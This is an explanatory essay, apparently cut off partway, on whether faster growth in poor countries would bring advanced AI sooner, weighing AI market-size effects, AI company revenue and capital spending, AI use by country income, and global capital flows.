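# Does faster growth in poor countries bring advanced AI sooner?

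## What is the question, and who has tried to answer it?

The question of whether faster growth in poor countries would bring advanced AI sooner involves both development economics and AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems under human control. It concerns AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching the best human experts. Growth in poor countries might shorten those timelines by giving AI companies more customers, more capital or cheaper supplies, but it might also lengthen them a little or have no effect. Those who raise the question are mostly donors and the researchers who advise them. Someone who gives to both malaria prevention and AI safety has reason to ask whether one gift works against the other. The worry goes back at least to a 2013 argument that faster growth of any kind brings dangerous AI closer and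 leaves less time to make it safe.

### How higher incomes could reach an AI laboratory

If a low-income country's economy grows by 7% a year for a decade instead of 4%, its output ends up about a third larger. Most of the difference will be catch-up growth, which a poorer country gains by adopting what richer countries already use, such as paved roads, better seed, a power grid and factories of a familiar design. None of this needs new science, so if the country's growth speeds up AI, it does so through research done in other countries.

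Growth in a poor country can speed up AI development elsewhere through sales, capital or supply. People and firms there can buy chatbots or software that includes an AI model. Households can save more, with some of the savings ending up in American shares and bonds. The country can also make copper, servers or trained engineers cheaper for everyone by supplying more of them. Each route can also slow AI development. A growing country builds its own roads and power stations, so it competes with data centres for savings, metal and gas turbines. Growth could therefore bring advanced AI sooner or delay it.

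Next, AI companies have to change how much they invest. Firms tend to invest more in a technology when they can earn more from it, which economists call the market-size effect. They measure its strength as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in investment that goes with a 1% change in market size. If a country that buys 0.1% of the world's AI services doubles its purchases, the market grows by 0.1%. With an elasticity of one, investment also grows by 0.1%.

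Extra investment then has to make some AI ability arrive sooner. Spending on AI is already rising so fast that adding a small percentage makes it reach each level days or weeks earlier. The earlier date also has to matter for safety. It gives researchers less time to learn how to control the systems, but how much that matters depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in a hazardous condition, so a shorter wait reduces it. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, however long one waits before taking it, so the case for delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

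These effects multiply, so a value near zero at any one step brings the total near zero. In a 2013 online discussion, a critic used similar reasoning against the broader claim that economic growth harms AI safety, listing the necessary steps, giving each at most even odds and putting the combination below 1%. The reply was that almost any event looks improbable if someone splits one path to it into many steps and leaves out the other paths. Both points apply here. The steps from investment to safety are all necessary, but income can reach AI companies by several routes, and showing that few poor people buy chatbots rules out only one of them.

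### What goes into frontier AI, and who pays for it

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them. That work requires compute, the computing power companies use to train and run models, and algorithms, the methods by which models learn. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Effective compute includes these gains, so a method that needs half as much computing for the same result counts as a doubling. Researchers find the algorithms, increasingly with the help of AI. All of this takes money, and because chips and buildings are so expensive, people usually measure the industry's effort by capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips.

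Four American companies dominate that spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and finds more than $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. That one quarter came to 84% of what the four spent in the whole of 2024. Their plans for the full year rose as it went on:

| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
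|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports a similar total and puts it at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Only part of this spending goes to frontier AI in the strict sense. Companies also use the same data centres to handle customers' everyday queries and to rent capacity to firms that build no models.

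Much of the money comes from advertising, online shopping, office software and ordinary cloud computing, which these companies sold long before the AI boom. In the third quarter, Google's search business took in $63.4 billion while its parent company spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). This widens the sales route, because a shopkeeper in Lagos who has never paid for an AI product still adds a little to Google's budget by buying an advertisement. But the older businesses no longer cover every company's spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and a company in that position has to borrow or draw down its reserves. The price of capital therefore matters more to AI than it did when these companies could pay for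 everything out of profits.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading laboratories without an old business of that kind, depend on customers and investors. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion over nine months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its net loss over the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment tied to financing agreements. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was only $567 million, so revenue from customers now nearly covers its running costs.

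OpenAI depends more on investors. In 2025 it took in $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, mainly its supplier of compute. Drawing on press reports, Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, much the same as two months before, and that it expected to burn $45 billion of cash over the year. A run rate is a loose measure, because a company calculates it by scaling up a recent period, sometimes a single month, to a full year. If we take OpenAI's at face value and multiply Anthropic's quarter by four, the two laboratories together sell about $118 billion a year, or a sixth of what the four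 giants plan to spend on capital goods in 2026.

The laboratories' computing bills overlap with the giants' spending, so adding the two would count some money twice. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. About $121 billion of the total is for Google's cloud, and part of that $121 billion will pay for data centres that Google has already counted as capital expenditure.

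Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers' use of tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Rijo counts more than 1,900 customers that each brought in over $1 million in the past twelve months, including about 250 that brought in over $10 million. Customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much as they did then.

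Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and no country's incomes have ever risen nearly that fast. Growth in AI revenue currently depends on how quickly organisations with money find uses for the models. Higher incomes in poor countries could increase the number of such organisations, but only over a decade or two.

Investment also seems to be held back at times by supply rather than by a lack of money. Chittum quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer: "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Fitzgerald notes that in October Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. In such a quarter, another million customers in Kenya or Bangladesh would have lengthened the queue for computing without adding any capacity. They would matter only later, by making investors more confident about the next round of data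 centres.

### Which countries count as developing

Developing economies are low- and middle-income countries, usually as defined by the World Bank, which classifies countries by gross national income per person. For its 2026 fiscal year, the upper limit was $1,135 for low-income countries, $4,495 for lower-middle-income countries and $13,935 for upper-middle-income countries; countries above that are high income. The World Bank adjusts these limits slightly each July for inflation. The newest classifications run from July 2026 to June 2027 and are based on 2025 incomes. ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of that list, has Eritrea as low income, Egypt as lower middle and Ecuador as upper middle. The term "poor countries" can therefore include places whose average incomes differ more than tenfold.

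China had become an upper-middle-income country by 2010 and was still one in 2025, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks* described it as "nearing high-income status", so it may be reclassified soon. When it is, the low- and middle-income group will no longer include its largest AI industry, even though the industry itself will not have changed. That is reason enough to treat China separately from other developing economies, but a stronger reason is that China builds leading models of its own, while the others so far mostly buy or borrow them.

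### World growth, growth in poor countries, and a single donation

Arguments about growth and AI often shift between broad and narrow claims. The broadest is that world economic growth speeds up AI. This is plausible over long periods, since a richer world can afford more research and more chips. The connection is weaker over shorter periods, because research is such a small part of world output that politics can easily outweigh the effect of growth. One participant in the 2013 discussion gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would slow the world economy but speed up research with military uses. In the present boom, AI investment has nearly tripled in two years while the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year. Causation also runs the other way, because new technology is one of the main sources of growth in rich countries.

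Even if faster world growth speeds up AI, growth in poor countries may not. If every country grew by an extra percentage point, most of the added dollars would go to rich countries, and much of the money would go to places near the AI laboratories and their main customers. People in Malawi or Nepal would spend the same number of extra dollars first on food and housing. Some of that money would eventually reach AI companies, but evidence about the United States doesn't settle how much.

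A single donation has an even smaller effect, because most charity for the global poor does not aim at growth. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead criticise this in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, an essay for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out where charity does the most good. By randomista development they mean aid that backs only what randomised trials can test, such as bed nets, deworming pills and cash transfers. They doubt that the vast majority of these programmes would be among the hundred best ways to raise growth, and point out that running more of them is not how Denmark became richer than Uganda. GiveWell, the best-known adviser to donors of this kind, directed $161 million to trial-tested charities in 2018. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together are spending that much about every two hours this year.

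For someone who gives to bed nets, the worry about AI timelines looks remote even before any estimate. It matters more for the alternative that Hillebrandt and Halstead prefer, which is to fund research and advocacy that might change a whole country's economic policy. In their model, such work could be thousands of times as cost-effective as cash transfers under favourable assumptions, and about as cost-effective as the best-tested charities under harsher ones. If the favourable assumptions hold, a modest donation could raise national output by billions of dollars. The benefit and any side effect on AI would both grow in proportion, so the donation's larger impact would not by itself make the trade-off worse.

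### How large people have thought the effect is

Very few people have written about this exact question, and there seems to be no published estimate of how much growth in developing economies would shift AI timelines. The question comes up in scattered forum comments, blog posts and essays on related subjects, most of which discuss it in only a sentence or two.

The most dismissive view came from a participant in the 2013 discussion, who thought growth in the poorest countries was good on balance, in part because it adds almost nothing to research and because national economies are fairly self-contained. The claim about research is hard to dispute for the poorest countries. The argument depends more on the claim about self-contained economies, which has to rule out effects through sales, savings and supplies, and which gets weaker for richer countries, from Eritrea to Egypt to Ecuador. A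 view about the poorest countries also leaves out most of the developing world's people and nearly all of its output.

In 2013 and 2014, a researcher writing about the long-run effects of charity distinguished two ways of counting growth. Wellbeing seems to follow doublings of income, so economists often add up the logarithms of people's incomes. Technology, on this view, probably depends more on total income. The recipients of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash by phone to very poor people, had average incomes of about $431 a year in 2012, after adjustment for local prices, against a world average of $11,964. An extra $431 would double a recipient's income but raise the income of someone at the world average by under 4%. If wellbeing follows the logarithm, the money does about twenty times as much good for the recipient, although world output rises by $431 either way. Chips are also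 sold at market exchange rates, at which the recipient's $431 is worth only about $240. Growth among the very poor can therefore improve their lives enormously while adding very little to the money available for AI.

The same researcher noted that poor countries spent a smaller share of their income on research. The poorest spent a small fraction of 1% and most of the richest spent over 1.5%, with China at 1.97% and India at 0.9%. These figures are more than a decade old, and a country's own research spending may be the wrong measure for AI. AI laboratories are in a few places but can get money from anywhere, so a country with no research budget could still help pay for frontier AI through what it buys.

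The essay against randomista development has two authors, and one of them wrote in a comment that the worry deserved careful thought, but that it was difficult to see how economic development in low- and middle-income countries could affect AI risk. The same author called China's growth something of a special case. That exception matters a lot, because China was very poor within living memory, and a forecaster who set it aside as a special case in 1980 would have missed the most important thing about it. Whether any country now in the lower income groups could repeat that path is a separate question from how much its consumers spend on chatbots.

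A later essay from the same movement argued the opposite, that moving resources from technologically advanced countries to poor ones would lower the risk from AI, because rich countries would have less to spend on frontier AI and poor countries would be unlikely to spend the money there. But most growth in poor countries does not come from transfers. When Vietnam builds a port with its own savings, it takes no money from California. The reasoning is sound for transfers that reduce AI investment, but aid budgets come out of taxes. Rich countries give less than half a per cent of their income in official aid. Hillebrandt and Halstead put the world total at around $180 billion a year, a quarter of what the four American companies will spend on capital goods in 2026. Even if aid doubled, the extra money would probably come mostly from ordinary consumption and other public spending.

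None of these writers put a number on the effect, and a phone call from August 2013 helps to explain why. *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (Karnofsky, Shulman, Wiblin and colleagues, 2013) records five people who worked on choosing good causes discussing "flow-through effects", the indirect and long-run consequences of doing good now. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, said that people understood very little about the long-run effects of relieving poverty, of economic development or of faster technological progress, and wanted far more work on them. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, agreed that the questions were important but doubted that anyone could make headway. He said that GiveWell would not trust the answer from rough calculations enough to drop a promising cause. That was a fair objection to forecasts running thousands of years ahead. The effect on AI timelines is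 a narrower question, and part of the evidence has become public since 2013, because the companies that build AI now report every few months what they earn and spend.

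## How much do customers in poor countries add to the market for AI?

Higher incomes in Kenya or Indonesia could affect AI companies most directly through sales. The effect on AI research depends on how much more research companies do when their market grows, and on how much of the market poor countries make up. Economists have measured the response to market growth, mostly for medicines. Poor countries' share of the AI market is harder to estimate, because AI companies publish much more about their users than about their sources of revenue.

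### What drug research shows about market size

It is hard to tell whether a large market leads firms to invent more, because a good invention also creates a large market. A drug that works will sell well, so sales and inventions would rise together even if firms ignored sales when they chose what to study. Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. It worked out which age groups used each category of drug and held that pattern fixed. As the baby boomers aged, the number of likely customers fell for young people's drugs and rose for middle-aged people's drugs. Drug companies had not caused this change, so if they brought out more drugs for the middle-aged, they were probably responding to it.

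When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1%, companies brought out about 4% more new drugs in it, excluding generics. "Potential market" here means the demand predicted from people's ages and incomes alone. Actual sales also seem to have risen by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market, so new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales, an elasticity of about one.

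Acemoglu and Linn's model shows why firms might respond in proportion. Firms compete to replace the best drug in a category, and they add research until another dollar of it no longer pays. Yearly research spending, *z*, then settles at

*z* = *π* − *r*/*δ*

where *π* is the yearly profit from the best drug, *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the number of new drugs per dollar of research. Suppose a new drug takes $1 billion of research on average and the interest rate is 5%, so that the last term is $50 million. A drug that earns $1 billion a year then attracts $950 million of research a year, and if its profit rises by 10%, research rises by 10.5%. A disease whose patients could bring in only $40 million a year attracts no research at all. Michael Kremer, whose work Acemoglu and Linn cite, argued that malaria gets too little research because the people who catch it can pay so little for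 a cure.

In one respect, customers in poor countries should matter more to AI development than to drug development. A company has to develop a malaria drug separately from its heart drugs, but it can sell the same AI model in Boston and Lagos. A dollar of profit from either city adds equally to the return on training the model.

Most other estimates of the market-size effect are lower. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used the part of drug sales in fourteen countries that followed from national income and deaths by disease. They found an elasticity of 0.23, which means that a market has to grow by about $2.5 billion to support one more new drug. They suggest the elasticity is low because competition cuts profit margins as a market grows, or because researchers have already found the easiest drugs. Most of the earlier estimates they review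 are around 0.5, but a few are far higher. For example, Amy Finkelstein used changes in American vaccine policy to estimate that 1% more revenue led to 2.75% more vaccines on the market.

For AI, a range from a quarter to one seems reasonable, and the lower half looks more likely for the next few years. Research on one kind of drug can grow quickly by taking scientists and money from another kind. But AI companies are already waiting for chips and data centres, so extra revenue may push up their prices before it pays for more research. Current sales are also a weaker guide to spending in AI than in medicine. OpenAI's budget, for example, depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

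### Why India has so many users and so little revenue

India has one of the largest groups of AI users in the world. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said over 100 million Indians used ChatGPT each week, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) gives the company's worldwide total as over 800 million users, so roughly one in eight was Indian.

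India accounts for very little of the spending in generative AI apps. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app stores, counted 3.8 billion downloads of these apps in 2025. Indians made 16% of the downloads but less than 1% of the in-app purchases by value, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). Other Sensor Tower figures, in Powered by AI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*, put India at roughly 20% of downloads and about 1% of purchases. On either set of figures, a download in India brings in about a twentieth as much as a download elsewhere.

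The amount is tiny in dollars. Dubach's *Where mobile money goes now* reports that people spent $1.25 billion inside generative AI apps in 2024 and $4.75 billion in 2025. One per cent of the 2025 total is less than $50 million. The United States, unlike India, accounts for a much larger share of ChatGPT's revenue (over 38%) than of its installations (10.3%), according to Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs*.

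Low incomes explain only part of this. Apps of all kinds earn about $0.03 per download in India, against more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to TechRepublic's *India’s App Boom Has a Revenue Problem* (2026). Many countries in those regions are also developing economies. TechRepublic attributes India's low figure mainly to how few users will pay a recurring fee and how small that fee has to be. India is therefore a poor guide to Brazil or Malaysia, where the average AI user probably spends more on AI.

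AI companies have also been giving Indians free access to plans they might otherwise have sold. Google offered a free year of its paid AI plan through the phone company Jio, and the search company Perplexity made a similar deal with Airtel. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, a paid plan. The Hans India reports that ChatGPT's revenue in India fell by 33% that month and by 32% in December. Perplexity ended its offer in January 2026 and OpenAI has since closed its own to new users, so the figures for 2025 may understate what Indians will pay. ChatGPT was already among the highest-earning apps in India in the first quarter of 2026.

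In-app purchases are only one part of AI revenue. They leave out subscriptions bought on a website, contracts with businesses, advertising, and API access, which lets a company build a model into its own software and pay for each token. These omissions matter because over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

India may do better on business sales than on phone apps. OpenAI ranks it among its top five countries by number of API users, though that doesn't show how much they spend. Within India, people use OpenAI's coding tools most in Telangana and Karnataka, which contain the technology centres of Hyderabad and Bangalore. Many firms there write software for foreign clients. When a bank in Chicago hires one of them, the firm's AI bill counts as Indian revenue but depends on American spending. Faster growth in India's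 own economy would do little to increase that part of the market.

### How much of AI revenue comes from developing economies?

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of where business revenue comes from. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a newswire item on the company's share-sale documents. The item appeared on 30 September, almost four weeks before Anthropic filed its public prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus put total revenue for 2025 at $4.585 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), so revenue from outside the United States was about $1.5 billion.

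Japan, Britain, Germany and other rich countries presumably supplied most of Anthropic's foreign revenue, but the newswire item gives no further breakdown. The size of economies allows a rough estimate. Developing economies other than China, where Anthropic does not operate, produce about 30% of the world's output outside the United States and China. If they spent the same share of their output on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as rich countries do, they would supply 30% of the foreign revenue, or 10% of the total. They almost certainly spend less. India produces around 4% of the world's output outside China but makes only 1% of AI app purchases, which suggests it spends at a quarter of the average rate or lower.

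The table gives estimates for three rates of spending. None of them is a figure that Anthropic has published.

| Developing economies' spending on Claude per dollar of output, compared with rich countries outside the US | Estimated share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Estimated amount |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | $460 million |
| Half | 6% | $270 million |
| A quarter | 3% | $150 million |

A reasonable middle estimate is that customers in poor countries make up about 5% of the market for AI, within a range of 3% to 10%. The share could be somewhat higher for OpenAI, because it relies more on consumers and more of them live in developing economies. If the share is 5%, doubling these countries' spending on AI would enlarge the market by 5%.

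About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, so the country billed may not be the country where people use the models. For instance, an American company may pay for its staff in Manila to use them. Anthropic has also grown so fast since 2025 that its new customers may be in different countries from its earlier ones.

### Does AI use rise with income?

The best public data on where people use AI come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of one means that a country's use is in proportion to its working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025. In the full report of September 2025, Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India still ranked second in total use, after the United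 States, because of its large population.

Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with twice the income per person would use Claude about 62% more per person. Poor countries therefore use Claude more per dollar of income than rich ones do.

Spending seems to follow a different pattern. Americans spent nearly $60 billion inside apps of all kinds in 2025 and Indians just over $1 billion, according to Business Standard (2026). That is about 240 times as much per person, while the average American's income is only about 30 times the average Indian's at market exchange rates. Taken at face value, the comparison implies that 1% more income goes with about 1.6% more spending. It covers only two countries, and India's app revenue is unusually low, so the true figure for AI is probably smaller. Still, it suggests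 that the 0.7 figure is a poor measure of revenue, because more of a country's existing users can afford to pay as it grows richer.

The economist Ilan Strauss disputes how well income explains even the use of AI. In *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), Strauss splits the countries into three equal groups by income instead of fitting one line to them all, and finds that the link "largely evaporates" in the middle group. Much of that result depends on the Seychelles, a tiny country with an implausibly high score for use, perhaps because people elsewhere route their internet traffic through it. Without the Seychelles, a 1% difference in income within the middle group goes with a 0.44% difference in use, and income explains about 17% of the variation.

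*Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss 2026), a companion analysis, gives figures for the other two groups of 0.76 among the poorest third of countries and 0.63 among the richest. Strauss's groups don't match the World Bank's, so the poorest third includes India and Indonesia. The middle group runs from South Africa to Poland and includes Chile and Romania, which the World Bank counts as high income. The objection therefore applies to countries like Brazil, Mexico and Thailand. In the poorest third, where most of the world's poor people live, Strauss finds a slightly stronger link than Anthropic did.

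Strauss is more convincing in warning against drawing too much from a comparison of countries at one moment. Richer countries also have better internet connections, more office work and more schooling. If those things drive the use of AI, a country that grows by exporting oil might not use much more of it. The comparison also covers only Claude, and people in a country that seems to use little AI may prefer ChatGPT.

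Following countries over time avoids some of these problems, but the record so far is short. Anthropic (2026) compared August with November 2025 and found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling further ahead, though low-use states within the United States were catching up quickly. Strauss found that over the same three months the index rose by 26% in the typical rich country, 22% in the typical poor country and 14% in the typical middle-income country. Three months of data can't show what a decade of growth would do, but they suggest that AI use was not spreading to poor countries quickly enough for them to become a large part of the market soon.

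The kind of work people do helps to explain why. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) matched Claude conversations to occupations in more than a hundred countries and measured how skewed AI use is towards better-paid jobs. A score of zero means it isn't skewed, and a score near one means that nearly all use is in the best-paid jobs. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers have professional jobs, but those jobs account for almost all the value that AI produces there.

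Fan and Nguyen value AI by the working time it saves, priced at local wages. Changing a piece of existing software with Claude saves about 3.2 hours. That time is worth about $130 to a firm that pays programmers $40 an hour, but only about $10 to one that pays $3 an hour. If running the model for the task costs $15, only the first firm saves money by using it. Low wages limit what firms in poor countries will pay for AI, even when the model works equally well for them. Fan and Nguyen estimate that low-income countries contribute a disproportionately small share of AI's worldwide value, partly because wages are low and partly because so few kinds of workers there use it.

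The type of growth therefore matters as well as the amount. Few of the people who gain from better harvests or new garment factories would use Claude at work. Growth in banking, software or government offices would add more customers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Claude use became less concentrated in well-paid jobs in 53 of 110 countries. Fan and Nguyen's data cover only conversations on Claude's website, and they expect that including business use through the API would make the concentration look stronger.

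### What free users cost

More users can also slow an AI company down. Answering them takes computing power, and when chips are scarce, that leaves fewer for training new models. Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing. If growth in poor countries mainly added non-paying users, its first effect on frontier AI could be a small delay.

ChatGPT takes a little over 60% of India's in-app spending on generative AI, or roughly $30 million a year. Divided among 100 million weekly users, that is about 30 cents per user per year, or a little over half a cent per week. If the computing for an average user's weekly questions costs more than that, OpenAI loses money on its Indian app users as a group. This rough estimate leaves out web subscriptions and business customers, which may make up the difference.

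Serving free users probably takes less computing power from training than one would expect from their number. A company can give them a smaller model and limit how many questions they ask. India's working day also falls largely during the American night, when chips that serve American customers are less busy. Training can use idle chips too, so serving users in India still takes some computing power from it, but the company can choose which use comes first. If free users held up an important training run, OpenAI could tighten their limits within days.

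In return, a company learns from free users where its models fail and gets a chance to sell to them later. Over several years it may also build more data centres to serve them, and could use some of that capacity for training. The delay is therefore most likely in the short run, while the supply of chips is fixed.

### Paying now for customers who may pay later

Investors may value free users for what they could spend in future, so growth in poor countries could affect AI companies before it increases their sales. In Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, the analyst Mohammad Faisal A estimates that AI companies would gain hundreds of millions of customers even if only 10% or 20% of India's digital users eventually subscribed. India has roughly a billion internet users, so the number would be closer to 100 to 200 million. If each paid $5 a month, they would bring in $6 billion to $12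 billion a year, or between 5% and 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined sales.

Sensor Tower expects in-app purchases of every kind in India to reach $1.25 billion in 2026. For the forecast to come true, Indians would have to spend five to ten times that much on AI alone. Faster economic growth would make this more likely, but most of the extra money would arrive years from now. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year would pay about 25 cents today for a dollar that arrives in ten years.

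Acemoglu and Linn's model gives another reason to expect a weak effect on research. A firm gains little by inventing a product long before its market grows, because a rival will probably have a better one by then. Drug companies do seem to start work 10 to 20 years ahead of demand, but developing a drug and getting it approved takes that long. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so no company needs to train one now for the Indian customers of 2036, although it might build a data centre or give away subscriptions to win their loyalty.

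These hopes could still lead investors to give India more weight than its current sales alone would suggest. India would account for about an eighth of the value of OpenAI's consumer business if investors valued every ChatGPT user equally, but about 1% if they looked only at current in-app purchases. Investors who know how little Indian users pay are likely to settle much closer to 1%, at least until the people who took the free plans have to decide whether to pay.

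## Does growth in poor countries supply capital for AI or compete for it?

A poor country that grows faster saves more, which lowers world interest rates, but it also invests more at home, which raises them. Suppose faster growth leads Indonesia to save an extra $20 billion a year. If it invests an extra $15 billion at home, it lends the other $5 billion abroad, and borrowing becomes very slightly cheaper for everyone, including AI companies. If it invests an extra $25 billion, it borrows $5 billion from abroad, and borrowing becomes very slightly more expensive.

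A country's current account shows whether it is a net lender to the rest of the world (a surplus) or a net borrower (a deficit). The current account is roughly what the country earns from abroad minus what it pays abroad, and it equals national saving minus investment at home.

### Why so little capital goes to poor countries

Poor countries have few machines and buildings per worker, so one more should be worth a lot there. In 1990 the American economist Robert Lucas worked out how much. In the simplest version of the model, as the lecture notes *Lucas (1990) “Why Doesn’t Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?”* present it, all countries have the same technology:

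*y* = *A x*<sup>*β*</sup>

Lucas took output per worker in the United States to be 15 times India's and capital's share of income to be 0.4. If capital alone explained that gap, an American worker would have about 870 times as much of it as an Indian worker. An extra dollar of capital would then earn 58 times as much in India as in the United States. Nearly all new investment should therefore have gone to countries like India, but very little did.

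Lucas's own explanation was that skilled people make each other more productive, which keeps returns high where there are many of them. Reinhart and Rogoff, in *Serial Default and the Paradox of Rich to Poor Capital Flows*, put more weight on the risk that poor countries will not repay. Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych, in *Why doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?*, compared several explanations using data from 1970 to 2000 and found that weak institutions mattered most. They estimated that foreign investment in Peru would quadruple if its institutions were as good as Australia's.

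The main objection is that the paradox may not exist. Francesco Caselli and James Feyrer found that returns to capital are about the same in rich and poor countries after adjusting for land, natural resources and the price of equipment. But this result depends on how economists measure returns. When *International Capital Allocations and the Lucas Paradox Redux* applies three earlier methods to newer data, the results variously confirm, reverse and reject the paradox. The paradox reappears with improved measurements.

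The pattern is also older than the data Lucas used. Britain exported huge amounts of capital between 1870 and 1913. *Where did British Foreign Capital Go?* (Clemens and Williamson, 2000) found that about two-thirds of it went to labour-scarce parts of the New World. Very little went to poor countries with plenty of workers.

Poor countries therefore compete with AI companies for capital much less than one would expect from their need for roads and power. They could compete more if their growth comes from better institutions. If Peru's courts were as good as Australia's, Peru would attract far more foreign money, some of which might otherwise have gone into American bonds.

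### Do faster-growing countries borrow more?

Lucas asked about rich and poor countries at one moment, but comparing poor countries that grew at different speeds shows the effect of growth better. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2007), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, made this comparison for 69 countries between 1980 and 2000. They calculated how much each country would have borrowed if its people could borrow and lend freely at the world interest rate. In their model, a country that is catching up with the richest has two reasons to borrow: new factories there earn high returns, and people who expect to be richer want to spend some of their future income now. A country that is falling behind would lend in the model.

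The data showed the opposite. In South Korea, output per worker grew by 5.4% a year and investment averaged 32% of output, yet the country received almost no net foreign capital. In Madagascar, output per worker fell by 1.3% a year and investment averaged 2.8% of output, but net inflows averaged 6% of output. According to the model, the average Asian country needed foreign capital worth 81% of its 1980 output for investment alone, but it borrowed 12.5%. The model also predicted that the average African country would send capital abroad, but it received capital worth more than 40% of its initial output.

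Fast-growing countries invested more, but their saving rose by even more. Gourinchas and Jeanne also cite an estimate that developing countries had paid for 90% of their capital stock out of their own savings. Benhima (2008) suggests that investment risk explains why saving and investment rose together, because people who put money into risky businesses at home also want safe foreign bonds in case those businesses fail. If the pattern still holds, faster growth in poor countries adds a little to the capital available for AI.

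The pattern may have more to do with governments than with growth. *Sovereigns, Upstream Capital Flows, and Global Imbalances* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2014) separated private from public money and found that private capital did flow, on balance, to countries with faster productivity growth, as textbook theory predicts. Lending between governments accounted for the reverse pattern. Public saving rose strongly with growth, while private saving showed no clear link to it. Gourinchas and Jeanne had already found that foreign aid didn't explain their result, but aid is only part of what governments lend each other. The published version of their paper (2013) called the puzzle "a saving puzzle" and linked it to governments' purchases of foreign reserves.

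Faster growth in Bangladesh might therefore lower world interest rates if its central bank builds up dollars, but raise them if it lets private investors bring money in. We can't tell which will happen from the growth rate alone.

### What the saving glut shows

Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made the best-known case that developing countries had become a source of cheap capital. In his speech *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit* (2005), he argued that a rise in saving abroad helped to explain both America's heavy borrowing and the world's low real (after-inflation) interest rates. His evidence was a comparison of current accounts in 1996 and 2003. The table regroups his figures, in billions of dollars.

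| Economy or region | 1996 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7 | 46 | +39 |
| South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong | −15 | 58 | +73 |
| Rest of developing Asia | −33 | 44 | +77 |
| Latin America | −39 | 4 | +43 |
| Middle East and Africa | 6 | 48 | +42 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | −14 | 5 | +19 |
| All developing economies, as Bernanke defined them | −88 | 205 | +293 |
| United States | −120 | −531 | −411 |

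Most economists at the time blamed America's current account deficit on its own low saving (Congressional Research Service 2005). On that view, foreigners merely lent Americans what they overspent. Bernanke replied that the deficit had grown by about $300 billion between 1996 and 2000, when the federal budget was in surplus. Germany and Japan had large budget deficits and still lent abroad. These are good arguments against blaming the budget alone, but we can't tell from current accounts whether foreigners' wish to lend or Americans' wish to borrow came first.

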